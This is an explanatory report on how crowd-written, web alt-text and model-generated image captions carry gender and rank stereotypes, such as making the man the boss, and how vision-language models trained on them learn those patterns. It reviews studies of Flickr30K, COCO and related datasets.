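# Gender and power stereotypes in image captions and in the models trained on them

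## What is image captioning data, and which models learn from it?

Image captioning data consists of images, each with one or more short texts that describe it. Researchers first collected such pairs to build software that writes captions. Developers now use similar data to train many kinds of vision-language models, including chatbots that answer questions about a photograph, search engines that find pictures from a typed phrase, and programs that draw a picture on request.

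Captions can contain unwarranted inferences, which are statements that go beyond what the image can show. For example, a photograph might show two people at a whiteboard in an office, one pointing at a chart and the other holding a notebook, with the caption "A manager shows a chart to his assistant." The chart and the pointing are visible, but the two people's jobs and difference in rank are not, and "his" is a guess from appearance. If such guesses follow a pattern across many captions, with men as managers and women as assistants, a model trained on the captions can learn that pattern. Which guesses are likely depends partly on who writes the captions and for what purpose.

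### Crowd-written captions

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the captions in the older datasets. For Flickr30K, Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, gathered 158,915 captions for 31,783 photographs, five for each, with a focus on people in everyday activities. They were interested in what sentences mean, and treated the meaning of a phrase as the set of images it describes, so "two dogs running" covers every picture that "two dogs running in the grass" covers, and more. The captions on their web page show that writers can describe the same scene very differently. One mentions a "grown lady" with "a frightened look", and another a "mom" who is having fun with her child.

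COCO, the other standard collection, had a more practical purpose, which was to provide material for training captioning software and a common way of scoring it (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks, followed a short list of rules to write five captions for each of 123,287 training and validation images. Each image has several captions because people can describe a scene in many equivalent ways, and the automatic scores compare a machine's sentence with all the human ones.

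Chen and colleagues also modelled word choice by estimating, for each word, the probability that a worker uses it when the corresponding thing is in the picture. That probability is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". To keep the model simple, they assumed that no worker uses a word when the thing is absent. This assumption causes little error for "elephant", but it excludes the problem studied here, which is that workers may write "manager" or "assistant" when nothing in the picture shows that someone holds that role.

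Some developers still pay people to describe images. For *Molmo2* (2026), Clark, Zhang and colleagues had annotators describe video clips aloud, because people give more detail when they talk than when they type. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model rewrote the transcript. PixMo-Cap, an earlier set of still-image captions, was made the same way. Its captions average 169 words, according to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

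### Alt-text from the web

Alt-text is the text that a web page attaches to an image. Browsers display it when the image fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors. The page's creator writes it for that page's visitors, and no one enforces a standard. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* reproduces a typical example, "front panel bracket cover for suzuki".

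Google's *Conceptual Captions* turned this material into about 3.3 million training pairs. Software extracted the alt-text, discarded unsuitable items and rewrote the rest. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) prints the raw text for one photograph, which names the musician Justin Timberlake, the festival, the date and the town. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software replaces a person's name with a general label, so a named actor becomes "actor". A cleaned caption can therefore state a job that the original writer knew but the picture doesn't show.

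LAION, a group that builds open datasets, worked on a much larger scale. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) drew some 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It excluded images with fewer than five characters of alt-text and pairs that scored below 0.3 on CLIP, OpenAI's model for scoring how well an image and a text match. Its successor, *LAION-5B* (2022), used nearly the same procedure to collect 5.85 billion pairs. Companies' private collections contain at least 100 billion, according to *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026). Nobody reads the captions one by one at these sizes. A filter like LAION's scores how well the text matches the image overall, so the whiteboard caption could pass with the words "manager" and "assistant" still in it.

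### Model-generated captions

Developers increasingly discard alt-text and train models on captions written by another model. *Lens* (2026), the Microsoft Lens Team's paper on its image generator, gives the usual reasons: alt-text is often short, vague or wrong, while users tend to type long, detailed requests. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to caption all 800 million training images, in about 109 words each on average. In a trial on 130 million images, a small generator trained on detailed captions did better than one trained on brief captions or on a mixture. Captioning is also not very expensive. A small open model captioned the whole of the image collection *GPIC* (2026) in about 1,500 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips.

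The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes recaptioning by models as the industry standard for image generators. Models that read images also rely on it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using a specially tuned earlier Qwen model to rewrite the captions of web images. That model received the original web text along with the image, so a job title in the alt-text can appear in the new caption. For *Mage-VL* (2026), the developers recaptioned about 350 million images. They had GPT-5 score trial captions to help them improve the captioning model's instructions.

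Alt-text is still used, however. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps it where it matches the image closely, uses a model to improve it where the match is moderate, and replaces it where the match is poor. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses the same images twice, with the original alt-text to train the part that processes images and with regenerated captions to train the full model. Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, was developed on web text, but *FineViT* (2026) reports a contrastive stage on 1.56 billion recaptioned pairs.

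The makers of closed models disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists training data only in general terms, such as web documents, images and audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the model card for a video generator, mentions "diverse synthetic captioning" among its safety measures. AIAL's *Gemma 4*, an outside assessment, marked down Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training data because the summary gave broad descriptions where the template asks for a list of large public sources. Outsiders cannot trace a stereotype in these systems back to a particular set of captions.

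Longer captions also leave more room for inference. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares a COCO caption with one in the style of ShareGPT4V, a caption set built with OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision. The COCO worker wrote that a girl is sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. The generated caption is a full paragraph that mentions a man on a couch in the background and describes his presence as suggesting "a family setting". The COCO captions averaged 11 tokens (words or parts of words), and the generated ones averaged 166.

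### How models learn from a pair

A captioning model, like any generative vision-language model, learns to predict the next word. One part of the system converts the whiteboard photograph into numbers that represent its visual features. A language model takes those numbers and the caption so far, "A manager shows a chart to", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The actual next word is "his". The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "his", which is about 1.6 if the probability was 0.2 and about 0.2 if it was 0.8. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process for every word in a great many captions.

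This calculation doesn't check whether the photograph supports "his". The model can reduce its penalty by using the person's appearance or by using patterns in language, where "his" may often appear with "manager". Wang and colleagues make the same point about a caption that begins with "A woman", which the language model may complete with a stereotype without using the image. Current systems start with many such patterns because developers usually build them around a language model that has already learned from text alone.

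A contrastive model writes nothing. It has one component for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, an embedding. During training the model receives a large batch of pairs, about 150,000 at a time in the case of Mistral's recent model *Clipstral* (2026). It compares every image with every text. For image *i*, with embedding v_i, the probability that it assigns to the correct text t_i is

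exp(γ v_i·t_i) / Σ_j exp(γ v_i·t_j)

where v_i·t_j measures the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, the sum runs over all texts in the batch, and γ is a learned number that sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. Training raises this probability, and likewise the probability of the correct image for each text. The whiteboard photograph moves closer to "A manager shows a chart to his assistant" and away from, say, "A dog runs along a beach". The only teaching signal, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes, is which text came with which image. Afterwards a user can classify a new photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a manager" and "an assistant" and picking the nearer one. If photographs of men came with the word "manager" more often, a new photograph of a man may land nearer to it.

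Image generators do the reverse, turning text into pictures. In *Lens*, one component converts the whiteboard photograph into a compact numerical form, and the training procedure mixes in random noise. The main model receives this noisy version and a numerical representation of the caption, and learns to predict how to get from the noise back to the image. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture in about 20 steps, guided by the user's text. A request for "a manager at a whiteboard" doesn't specify gender, but the picture usually has to, so the model relies on what it learned about how managers look.

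Developers also use existing models of these kinds to build new ones. The part of Qwen3-VL that processes images started out as SigLIP-2, a contrastive model, and many of Qwen3-VL's training captions came from an earlier generative model. An association in web text can therefore enter a finished system in more than one way.

### Perceived gender

To study bias in this data, researchers need to know which images show women and which show men. They cannot ask most of the people photographed, so they use perceived gender, the gender an observer assigns from appearance. Wang and colleagues, for example, used labels that classify the largest person in each COCO image as male or female. Perceived gender is in one respect the right measure for a study of stereotyping, because caption writers also react to how a person looks.

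Most studies use two gender categories because captions mostly use words like "man" and "woman", and a statistical comparison needs large groups. A few add options for doubtful cases. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used "female", "male", "mixed" for a region showing people of different genders, and "unclear". The study used software to label almost 200 million detected people, leaving out figures less than 30 pixels across because automatic labels became unreliable below that size. Two people checked 648 images and found no case in which the software had confused male with female. But the software had sometimes relied on clothing to assign a gender when most of the person was hidden and the checkers chose "unclear".

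An "unclear" label records that the observer could not tell the person's gender. It does not identify anyone as non-binary, and the labels "male" and "female" do not show how a person identifies. Studies that use these categories therefore measure almost nothing about how captions treat non-binary people, or trans people whom observers misread. To calculate a rate of "gender error", Hirota and colleagues count captions that disagree with a gender label, but the label can be wrong about the person.

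### Representational harm

Wang and colleagues use "representational harm" to mean portraying some social groups less favourably than others, which affects what people believe about those groups. A caption can cause this harm without leading to a decision about anyone. For example, no one in the whiteboard photograph loses a job or a loan because of the caption.

They divide such harm into five types, following a scheme that Katzman and colleagues devised for image tagging, and the invented caption can illustrate them all. The word "his" imposes a gender on someone, which denies that person the chance to self-identify. Treating short hair or a suit as naturally male reifies a social group, meaning that it presents a product of history and culture as a fact of nature. Stereotyping happens when captions keep attaching "manager" to men and "assistant" to women. It shows up only across many captions,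 since some men do manage assistants and a single caption may be accurate. Leaving out the person with the notebook could contribute to erasing, if such omissions fell mainly on one group. The last type, demeaning, portrays a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect.

Captions can harm both the people in the pictures and the people who receive the captions, but Wang and colleagues measure only harms to the people in the pictures. Blind and low-vision users often cannot check a description against the image, so they may trust an inferred job title like "manager" as much as a visible object like "whiteboard". Developers often cite these users as the reason for building captioning systems, yet Wang and colleagues point to research finding that captions in COCO and Conceptual Captions often fail to meet their stated needs. People who use image search and image generators may never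 see a caption. When they type "manager", they see faces but not the text that linked those faces to the word.

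## What do annotators write that the picture does not show?

Image 8063007 in Flickr30K shows a young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and facing each other. Five crowdworkers each wrote a caption for it, and *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) compares their captions with what the photograph shows.

The first annotator described only what is visible, a blond girl and a bald man with crossed arms looking at each other. The second wrote that "her boss" is scolding a worker in "a stern lecture". The third wrote that "a manager" is talking to "an employee" about job performance. The fourth wrote that "her boss" is criticizing the girl, and called her "hot". The fifth described the pair as employees of Sonic, an American fast-food chain, talking about work.

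Four of the five therefore added details that cannot be seen in the photograph, such as the pair's jobs, their ranks or the subject of their conversation. Two annotators explicitly made the woman the subordinate. The one who wrote about a manager and an employee did not specify which was which, although van Miltenburg takes the captions to suggest that the man is the manager. Nobody made the woman the boss. Gender may not be the only reason, since crossed arms can look stern and the word "girl" suggests that annotators saw someone young.

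The Flickr30K rules, reprinted in *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018), forbid "unfounded assumptions about what is occurring" and tell annotators to mention only things that appear in the image. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier used this procedure for a smaller predecessor, Flickr8K, and believed that it produced captions containing only what people could get from the image. But the rules don't explain what counts as unfounded or who will read the captions. An annotator who sees a telling-off in the photograph may not think of "boss" as an assumption.

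Earlier researchers had complained that speculative captions made the data less accurate and less consistent. Van Miltenburg worries about too much consistency. The five captions for an image would partly correct one another if every annotator guessed differently, but guesses based on a shared stereotype reinforce one another.

### Biased wording and unwarranted inference

Van Miltenburg divides stereotyped description into linguistic bias and unwarranted inferences. Linguistic bias is a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social group of the person described, so it shows up only when someone compares many captions. For example, an annotator who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving useful detail, and the phrase is evidence of bias only if annotators regularly leave out "boys" when boys are playing. A reader can spot an unwarranted inference in a single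 caption by checking the caption against the picture.

After looking through part of Flickr30K, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six kinds.

| Kind of inference | What annotators wrote | What the picture leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A manager is discussing job performance | What the two people are talking about |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American | Whether the person has any connection with the United States |
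| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game | Which event they are attending |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness to have some fun | Why he is climbing |
| Relation | Small children are siblings, or a man and a woman are lovers | How the people know each other |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer | What he does for a living |

The categories overlap. "Her boss" is a claim about both status and the relation between two people, and van Miltenburg uses the same photograph to illustrate inferences about activity. Rank has no category of its own. "Status or occupation" covers a student, a designer and presumably a boss, so even a full count under that heading would not show how often annotators rank one person above another. Gender has no category either, although *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*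 (2019) found that COCO annotators also guess gender when they cannot see it.

Some of the guesses are probably right. Many adults photographed with small children are their parents, and a scolding at work often comes from a boss. But an inference is unwarranted when the picture doesn't support it, even if it is true.

### Why people write this way

Social psychologists had studied biased wording long before anyone applied their work to image captions. *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019) reviews this research and explains much of it by how well a person fits a stereotype. Speakers readily use a plain noun such as "surgeon" for someone who fits. For someone who doesn't, they look for a narrower label and, if they can't find one, add a word, as in "female surgeon", "male nurse" or "tough woman". Naming a trait only when it departs from what people expect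 is called marking.

Marking can preserve a stereotype even though it draws attention to an exception. The added word creates a subtype, a small group of exceptions within the larger category. Someone who thinks of an acquaintance as one of the "tough women" can go on believing that women in general are not tough. For image 8063007, the theory predicts that if the woman had seemed to be in charge, some annotators would have written "a female manager", even though the man was called just "a manager".

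The choice of noun matters too. In experiments that Beukeboom and Burgers review, people who read that someone was "an athlete" expected more of the other traits associated with athletes than people who read that the person was "athletic". They also saw the person's habits as more permanent. "Boss", "worker" and "employee" are nouns of this kind. An annotator who wrote "a man is telling off a woman" would still be interpreting the scene, but not giving either person a fixed position.

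Speakers also word behaviour differently when it surprises them:

- They describe expected behaviour in general terms and unexpected behaviour in specific ones. A woman in tears "is emotional", while a man in tears "is crying".
- They explain what they did not expect. The man is crying "because he has a rough day", but the woman's tears need no reason.
- They use negation. Only someone who expects refuse collectors to be stupid has much reason to say that one of them "was not stupid".

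Van Miltenburg found a harmless negation in a Flickr30K caption about a boy eating pie "without utensils". The annotator evidently thinks people should eat pie with a fork. A reader can see this expectation without counting anything, unlike the one behind "a girls basketball game". Van Miltenburg also likened the guesses about goals to the habit of explaining surprises, but did not test whether annotators explain odd scenes more often than ordinary ones.

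It is less clear how well this research carries over to captions. Beukeboom and Burgers point out that most of the experiments used artificial sentences and studied one kind of bias at a time. In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, Beukeboom (2025) examines freely written text and identifies generalization across individuals, situations and time as the main way language spreads stereotypes. A caption describes particular people at a particular moment, which leaves less room for generalizing. But the word "boss" still generalizes across time, because it describes one moment between two people as a lasting relationship.

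People also tend to pass on information that fits a stereotype, partly because they expect their listeners to agree with it. This tendency can weaken or reverse when they want to inform someone or to describe an individual accurately. Caption writers are supposed to inform, but they don't know who will read their captions. They also have to write something about every picture, and may fear that the requester will reject a safe but very general caption, such as "Two people are standing in a room", as poor work. This pressure could encourage even annotators with no strong stereotypes to guess, and the stereotypical guess would be the easiest to make.

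### English, Dutch and German captions

Most of this evidence concerns captions by English-speaking annotators, and the habits might be peculiar to them. To find out, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compares newly collected Dutch captions for some of the Flickr30K photographs with the English captions and an existing German set. The comparison covers 1,014 images, each with five captions per language. Negation, ethnic marking and unwarranted inferences appear in all three languages, but the evidence is not equally strong for each.

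They counted 27 negations in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch. Negation is rare in every language, at about one caption in 200 or fewer, but the English figure is about two and a half times the Dutch one, although they describe the rates as approximately the same. Only 72 people wrote the whole Dutch collection, so the style of a few individuals could affect such small numbers. Annotators in different languages used negation for the same picture in only four cases. One of these pictures shows a man with two prosthetic legs, whom annotators in all three languages described as having no legs.

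Ethnic marking was more uniform across the three languages. Dutch and German annotators mentioned that someone was white only to contrast that person with someone else in the picture, and the English captions had just five exceptions. Van Miltenburg had already noted in 2016 that annotators often call a baby black or Asian but hardly ever call one white. White people are the majority in all three countries, which may be why annotators treat whiteness as the default.

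Van Miltenburg and colleagues discuss two studies of Asian annotators that fit this explanation. In both, what annotators mentioned depended on what they were used to. In one study, English-speaking annotators called a woman with a camera "Asian", while Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". In the other, Japanese annotators used words like "foreign" and "overseas" for pictures from COCO, most of which come from Europe and the United States, until the researchers told them to stop.

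The comparison gives examples of unwarranted inferences but does not count them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report finding such inferences throughout the Dutch and German captions, especially about women with infants, whom annotators often took to be the infants' mothers. Annotators in all three languages called an older woman in one photograph the grandmother. One German annotator described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. The researchers expect the other captions of the same image to dilute an extreme guess like that one, but the other captions do not help with "mother" or "grandmother", because many annotators choose those words. The examples show that Dutch and German annotators make the same sorts of guesses about women and family, but none of the examples concerns authority at work.

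The study also suggests that a good caption can contain more than what is visible. One Dutch annotator correctly placed a photograph in the Tuileries garden in Paris, while an American thought it showed the Washington Monument. Dutch annotators recognized a street organ that English-speaking annotators called a "strange looking" trailer or an "unusual looking vehicle". These annotators all used background knowledge, as did those who wrote "her boss". But someone with the right knowledge can identify a landmark or a street organ by its features, and usually can't identify a boss that way.

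The researchers note that they cannot generalize to all people from three Germanic languages spoken in Western countries, and that their explanations are untested. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) covers more languages and more varied images, and uses software instead of manual inspection, but it studies which things annotators mention, not what they infer about people.

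### Does it matter who the annotator is?

Researchers cannot answer this question from Flickr30K because they know too little about who wrote its captions. They cannot check, for instance, whether the annotators who wrote "her boss" were men.

In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers in India and the United States to describe "the image content" of 597 portraits of men and women, giving ten words or short phrases for each portrait. Everyone pictured had a neutral expression and wore a grey T-shirt against a white background. Although the portraits showed so little, about half of the responses (51% in India and 55% in the United States) included at least one abstract tag, meaning a personality trait, an emotion or a judgement such as "diligent", "caring" or "normal".

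The workers' country made a modest difference. American workers mentioned gender, race, facial shape and emotion more often, and Indian workers made more judgements. A tag's position in the list mattered more. Only 3 to 5% of workers began with an abstract tag, and most abstract tags came late, after workers had run out of obvious features. Asking for longer descriptions may therefore bring in more guesswork.

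To study whether the annotator's gender affects descriptions, Otterbacher and colleagues compared white men with white women, the two largest groups of American annotators. Earlier research predicted that people would describe members of their own group more abstractly. The men did the reverse, using abstract tags in 82% of their descriptions of white women and 48% of those of white men. The women used them in 61% of their descriptions of white women and 57% of those of white men.

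Otterbacher and colleagues compared the two groups of workers in this way for all eight groups of people in the portraits. The difference between 82% and 61% has the strongest statistical support of the eight, but it falls just short of significance (z = 1.94, where a two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96). The result is not firm, but it justifies repeating the experiment. Each list of tags also described only one person, so the study cannot show whether women and men choose different people as the boss when a picture shows two.

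Annotators can also influence one another. In Otterbacher's earlier experiment, *Social Cues, Social Biases*, crowdworkers' wording became more biased when they could see an image's "popular tags".

### How often do annotators make the man the boss?

The 2016 paper gives no figure for how many captions contain an unwarranted inference, or for how often annotators describe a man rather than a woman as the boss. Van Miltenburg built a viewer that showed each image with its captions, and recommended leafing through the collection until an interesting pattern appeared. That is a reasonable way to discover what kinds of guesses annotators make, but it favours striking examples. Image 8063007 shows that such captions exist in a widely used dataset, but not that they are typical.

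Later work is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it. In *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg and colleagues started from 19,634 different phrases that Flickr30K annotators had used for people. They kept the 5,526 that ended in "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "male", "female" or a plural of these, and sorted what remained after cleaning into 20 categories. These include occupation, with examples such as "executive" and "bartender", and social group, with "unemployed" and "high class". The study does not report how common each category is. It also excludes the phrases that matter most here, such as "her boss" and "a manager", because they don't end in one of these gendered words.

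The same paper cites Face2Text, a collection of face descriptions whose creators checked a portion and found that 46% of those descriptions mentioned some inferred property. This supports Otterbacher and colleagues' finding that people guess a lot even from a face alone, but the figure covers all kinds of inference.

*Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) found stereotyped associations in sentences written by crowdworkers, using a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The workers had read Flickr30K captions and written new sentences that were true, possibly true or false of the same scene. Because they were instructed to go beyond the caption, the result shows what people infer when asked to, but not how often they do so unprompted.

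van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, looked at the output of nine captioning systems. Words about attractiveness, like the "hot" in image 8063007, went almost exclusively to women and children. The study recorded nouns for status and occupation too, but did not break them down by gender.

A search found no later count of whom annotators call the boss in human-written captions. The closest study is *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), which measures how rank is associated with gender in pictures of two people, but those pictures were generated by software. A count for human captions would need photographs of a man and a woman in which nothing indicates rank. It would also have to account for age, posture and clothing, since any of these could lead an annotator to see one person as senior.

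### The case against removing the guesses

Van Miltenburg does not recommend deleting stereotyped language from the captions. One reason is that the captions record how people describe pictures, and deleting this language would make the record less representative. Another is that software sometimes has to interpret what people write. A person who searches for "baseball player" probably means a man, and a program that accounts for this is more likely to find the right picture.

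For software that writes captions, however, van Miltenburg accepts that suppressing stereotypes may be useful. The 2016 paper suggests training on captions in several languages, so that a model gives less weight to what only one country's annotators notice. The 2017 comparison makes this look less promising, because mixing languages could help with differences such as "Asian" and "middle-aged", but not with guesses that English, Dutch and German annotators all make.

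The paper also proposes that models learn two separate layers, one for what the picture shows and one for what people assume about it. For image 8063007, the crossed arms would belong to the first layer and the boss to the second. A system could then use the assumptions to understand a request but leave them out when describing an image. This would keep the information that deletion destroys, but van Miltenburg presents it as a challenge for future research.

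The argument for keeping the captions intact is strong when researchers use them to study how people write, but much weaker when developers use them as examples of correct output. Van Miltenburg acknowledges that training and testing models on such data teaches them to be biased. *Talking about other people* calls for guidelines on which labels suit which situations. It warns that automatic descriptions of someone's religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good, and that agreement among annotators does not make a label true. Developers who want to delete the guesses or store them separately must first find them, and van Miltenburg knew of no easy way to do that automatically.

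## How do crowd-written captions assign gender?

Gender bias in a captioned dataset can mean several things. For example, an annotator may have called a distant surfer in a wetsuit "a man". The dataset may have unequal numbers, with more photographs of men than of women. It may have unequal contexts, with men shown surfing more often than their overall share would predict. Or the annotator may have guessed the surfer's gender because nobody could tell it from the picture. Adding photographs of women, including women who surf, would correct the numbers and the contexts, but correcting the guess requires changing the caption.

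Researchers often merge these problems, partly because COCO doesn't record the gender of the people in its images. Many take gender from the captions instead, including captions whose writers guessed.

### How many men and women are in the pictures?

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, labelled a COCO image "women" if at least one of its five captions contained a female word and none contained a male word. They labelled images of men the same way and left out images with more than one person. They report about one woman for every three men in COCO. Three evaluators checked 400 of the labels and confirmed 92% of those for women and 95% of those for men. The errors were mostly images in which the evidence of gender was too vague.

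*Balancing the Picture* (2023), a study of ways to correct image datasets, applied a similar rule to all 118,287 training images in the 2017 version of COCO. The rule marked 30,541 images as male and 11,781 as female, a ratio of 2.6 to one. The other 64% got no label because their captions contained words for both genders or for neither.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had people judge gender from the pictures instead of the captions. They selected 28,315 people from COCO's 2014 validation images, leaving out anyone whose bounding box was smaller than 5,500 pixels. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each person as male, female or "unsure", and the majority answer became the label. Of the people selected, 47.4% were labelled male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure, with no consensus on the rest. Workers disagreed most often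 about children, people with hidden faces and people who didn't fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair. They also judged skin colour, and only 226 of the 15,762 images were of women with darker skin.

Two datasets record what people call the things in a picture. Visual Genome contains 108,000 photographs in which crowdworkers identified objects and people. ManyNames uses 25,000 of these photographs, and new workers named one highlighted object or person in each, giving about 31 names per image. In *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) counted the names "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in both datasets. "Woman" and "girl" made up 32.7% of these names in Visual Genome but 47.6% in ManyNames, which is close to the 49.6% of the world's population who are women and girls.

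ManyNames is more balanced because its creators limited how many images each category could contribute. They did this for variety and took no specific steps to balance gender. The remaining gap comes from children, with 14.4% boys and 7.9% girls. The choice of photographs can change the numbers a great deal.

The table gives the female share of everyone to whom a study assigned a gender.

| Dataset | Where the gender comes from | Female share | Study |
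|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Captions | About 25% | Tang and colleagues |
| COCO, 2017 training images | Captions | 28% | *Balancing the Picture* |
| COCO, 2014 validation images | Workers who looked at each person | 33% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Visual Genome | Names for people | 33% | Harrison and colleagues |
| ManyNames | Names for people | 48% | Harrison and colleagues |

The female share of COCO is lower when measured from captions than from direct labels. The studies cover different images and count them differently, so this gap does not prove that annotators describe women as men. When Zhao and colleagues classify each image by its largest person instead of counting everyone, the female share they find falls to 31%.

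### Where do men and women appear?

About 90% of COCO's surfboard images show only men, according to Tang and colleagues. For each of the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, they calculated

count(object, men) / (count(object, men) + count(object, women))

where each count is the number of images that show the object with someone of that gender. A value of 0.5 means that the object appears equally often with men and women. The average was 0.65, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men.

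That last figure mostly reflects unequal numbers of men and women rather than stereotyped contexts. If three quarters of the people in a dataset are men, an object with no connection to gender will score about 0.75. Surfboards score well above that, so they are particularly associated with men. The average object scores below it, so some of the objects that "lean male" must appear with women more often than women's share of the images would predict.

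*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that searches image datasets for patterns such as differences in the contexts where women and men appear. In COCO, it found women more often indoors, in shopping and dining scenes, and near furniture and appliances. Men appeared more often on sports fields, in water or snow, and with vehicles.

Counting objects can miss differences in what people are doing. Wang and colleagues also examined OpenImages, a large collection of photographs with labels for people and objects. The number of photographs with an organ (the musical instrument) did not differ significantly between men and women, but the men were closer to it. The researchers measured the distance between the centres of the person and the organ, then divided it by the square root of the product of their areas to roughly adjust for how far away the camera was. The men were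 usually playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room. An annotator who describes these pictures accurately will write about male organists more often, even without guessing.

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, tested how much a person's surroundings in an image reveal about their labelled gender. They trained a classifier to distinguish images labelled male from images labelled female, then covered parts of the images. Their score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair of images, one of each gender, in the right order, so 50% is chance. The classifier scored 93.4% on complete COCO images and 70.8% when a rectangle hid the person. The average amounts of red, green and blue in the image were enough to score 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grass and many of the women were close to the camera.

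These are spurious features, which correlate with gender in a dataset but are not gender itself. The 70.8% also depends on the person's size and position, which the rectangle still shows. The audits' results on size conflict. In REVISE, men filled 27% of a COCO image on average and women 14%, but Meister and colleagues found that the body poses their classifier most strongly associated with women were the larger ones.

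Sport is the clearest case of unequal contexts, and it also affects word choice. Although ManyNames is nearly balanced by gender overall, women and girls appear in only 30.2% of its pictures of people playing sports. Harrison and colleagues compare this with women's actual share of participants, which is about 44% in American college sport and 45% among English adults. They also examined 1,746 pictures that some workers had named with a plain gender word, such as "woman", and others with a sporting word, such as "surfer". Sporting names made up 46% of the names for men and boys and 35% of those for women and girls. For one picture of a woman surfing, 16 workers wrote "woman" and 14 wrote "surfer", while for a similar picture of a man, six wrote "man" and 24 wrote "surfer".

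Harrison and colleagues conclude that people are less inclined to think of a female athlete as an athlete. This fits Beukeboom and Burgers's account, in which speakers readily use a plain noun for someone who matches a stereotype. But Harrison and colleagues' statistical model included only the person's gender, not the sport. Caption writers can call baseball players "batter", "pitcher" or "catcher", so a surplus of men among the baseball players could explain part of the gap between men and women. Comparing men and women within each sport would show whether it does.

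### When do annotators guess?

The REVISE audit tested for the male default, the tendency to call a person male when their gender is unclear. Wang and colleagues looked for people who covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or in whom face-detection software found no face. In COCO, where the gender labels came from the captions, 77% of the images with such a person had a male label. In a sample of 100,000 OpenImages pictures, where annotators label people directly, the figure was 69%.

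The ratio of male to female labels varied by setting. Male labels were 2.9 times as common as female ones in scenes of outdoor sports fields and parks, but only 1.2 times as common in shopping and dining scenes. Wang and colleagues describe sports fields and parks as the places where annotators were most likely to default to male, although their ratios are higher for transport scenes, at 4.2 indoors and 4.5 outdoors.

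These figures are weaker evidence of guessing than they first appear. Meister and colleagues put the male share at 69.2% for COCO as a whole and 62.9% for OpenImages, so the hard-to-identify people were only six to eight percentage points more male than usual. Annotators would produce most of the 77% by guessing in proportion to what they normally see. They could also produce it by identifying gender correctly. Software may find no face on someone seen from behind, even when hair, build and clothes make the person's gender fairly clear to an annotator, and there may have been more men on the sports fields. The audit has no independent record of these people's gender.

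In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava and Forsyth compared the five captions that COCO provides for each image. Some of their examples show annotators agreeing on a gender that they could not see. Someone surfing river rapids is "a man" in three captions and "a person" in the other two. A figure curled up in a blanket is a "woman" or "girl" in three. Three annotators wrote "man" for someone barely in the frame who is holding a video-game controller. Bhargava and Forsyth had the impression that annotators guessed "male" much more often, but they gave no count, because that would require first finding all the images in which gender is unclear.

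Among images whose captions all describe a single person, 615 have captions that disagree about gender, with at least one using a male word and another a female word. Sometimes the annotators could not have known the person's gender. Two annotators called a small child in a school uniform a "boy", two wrote "girl", and the fifth wrote "child". In other cases the annotators were careless. Two of five wrote that a man was carrying a surfboard along a beach, although the photograph clearly shows a woman.

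Bhargava and Forsyth also infer that annotators mistake women for men more often than men for women, perhaps because they see so many pictures of men. In 77 images, four annotators used a female word and one used a male word, while the reverse happened in 47. COCO has fewer women, so the difference in rates is larger, with one lone dissenter for every 39 images that all five annotators called female and one for every 108 that all five called male. The inference assumes that four annotators who agree are right, which the surfer in the rapids gives some reason to doubt. The 615 images also leave out guesses that all the annotators shared, which may be more common.

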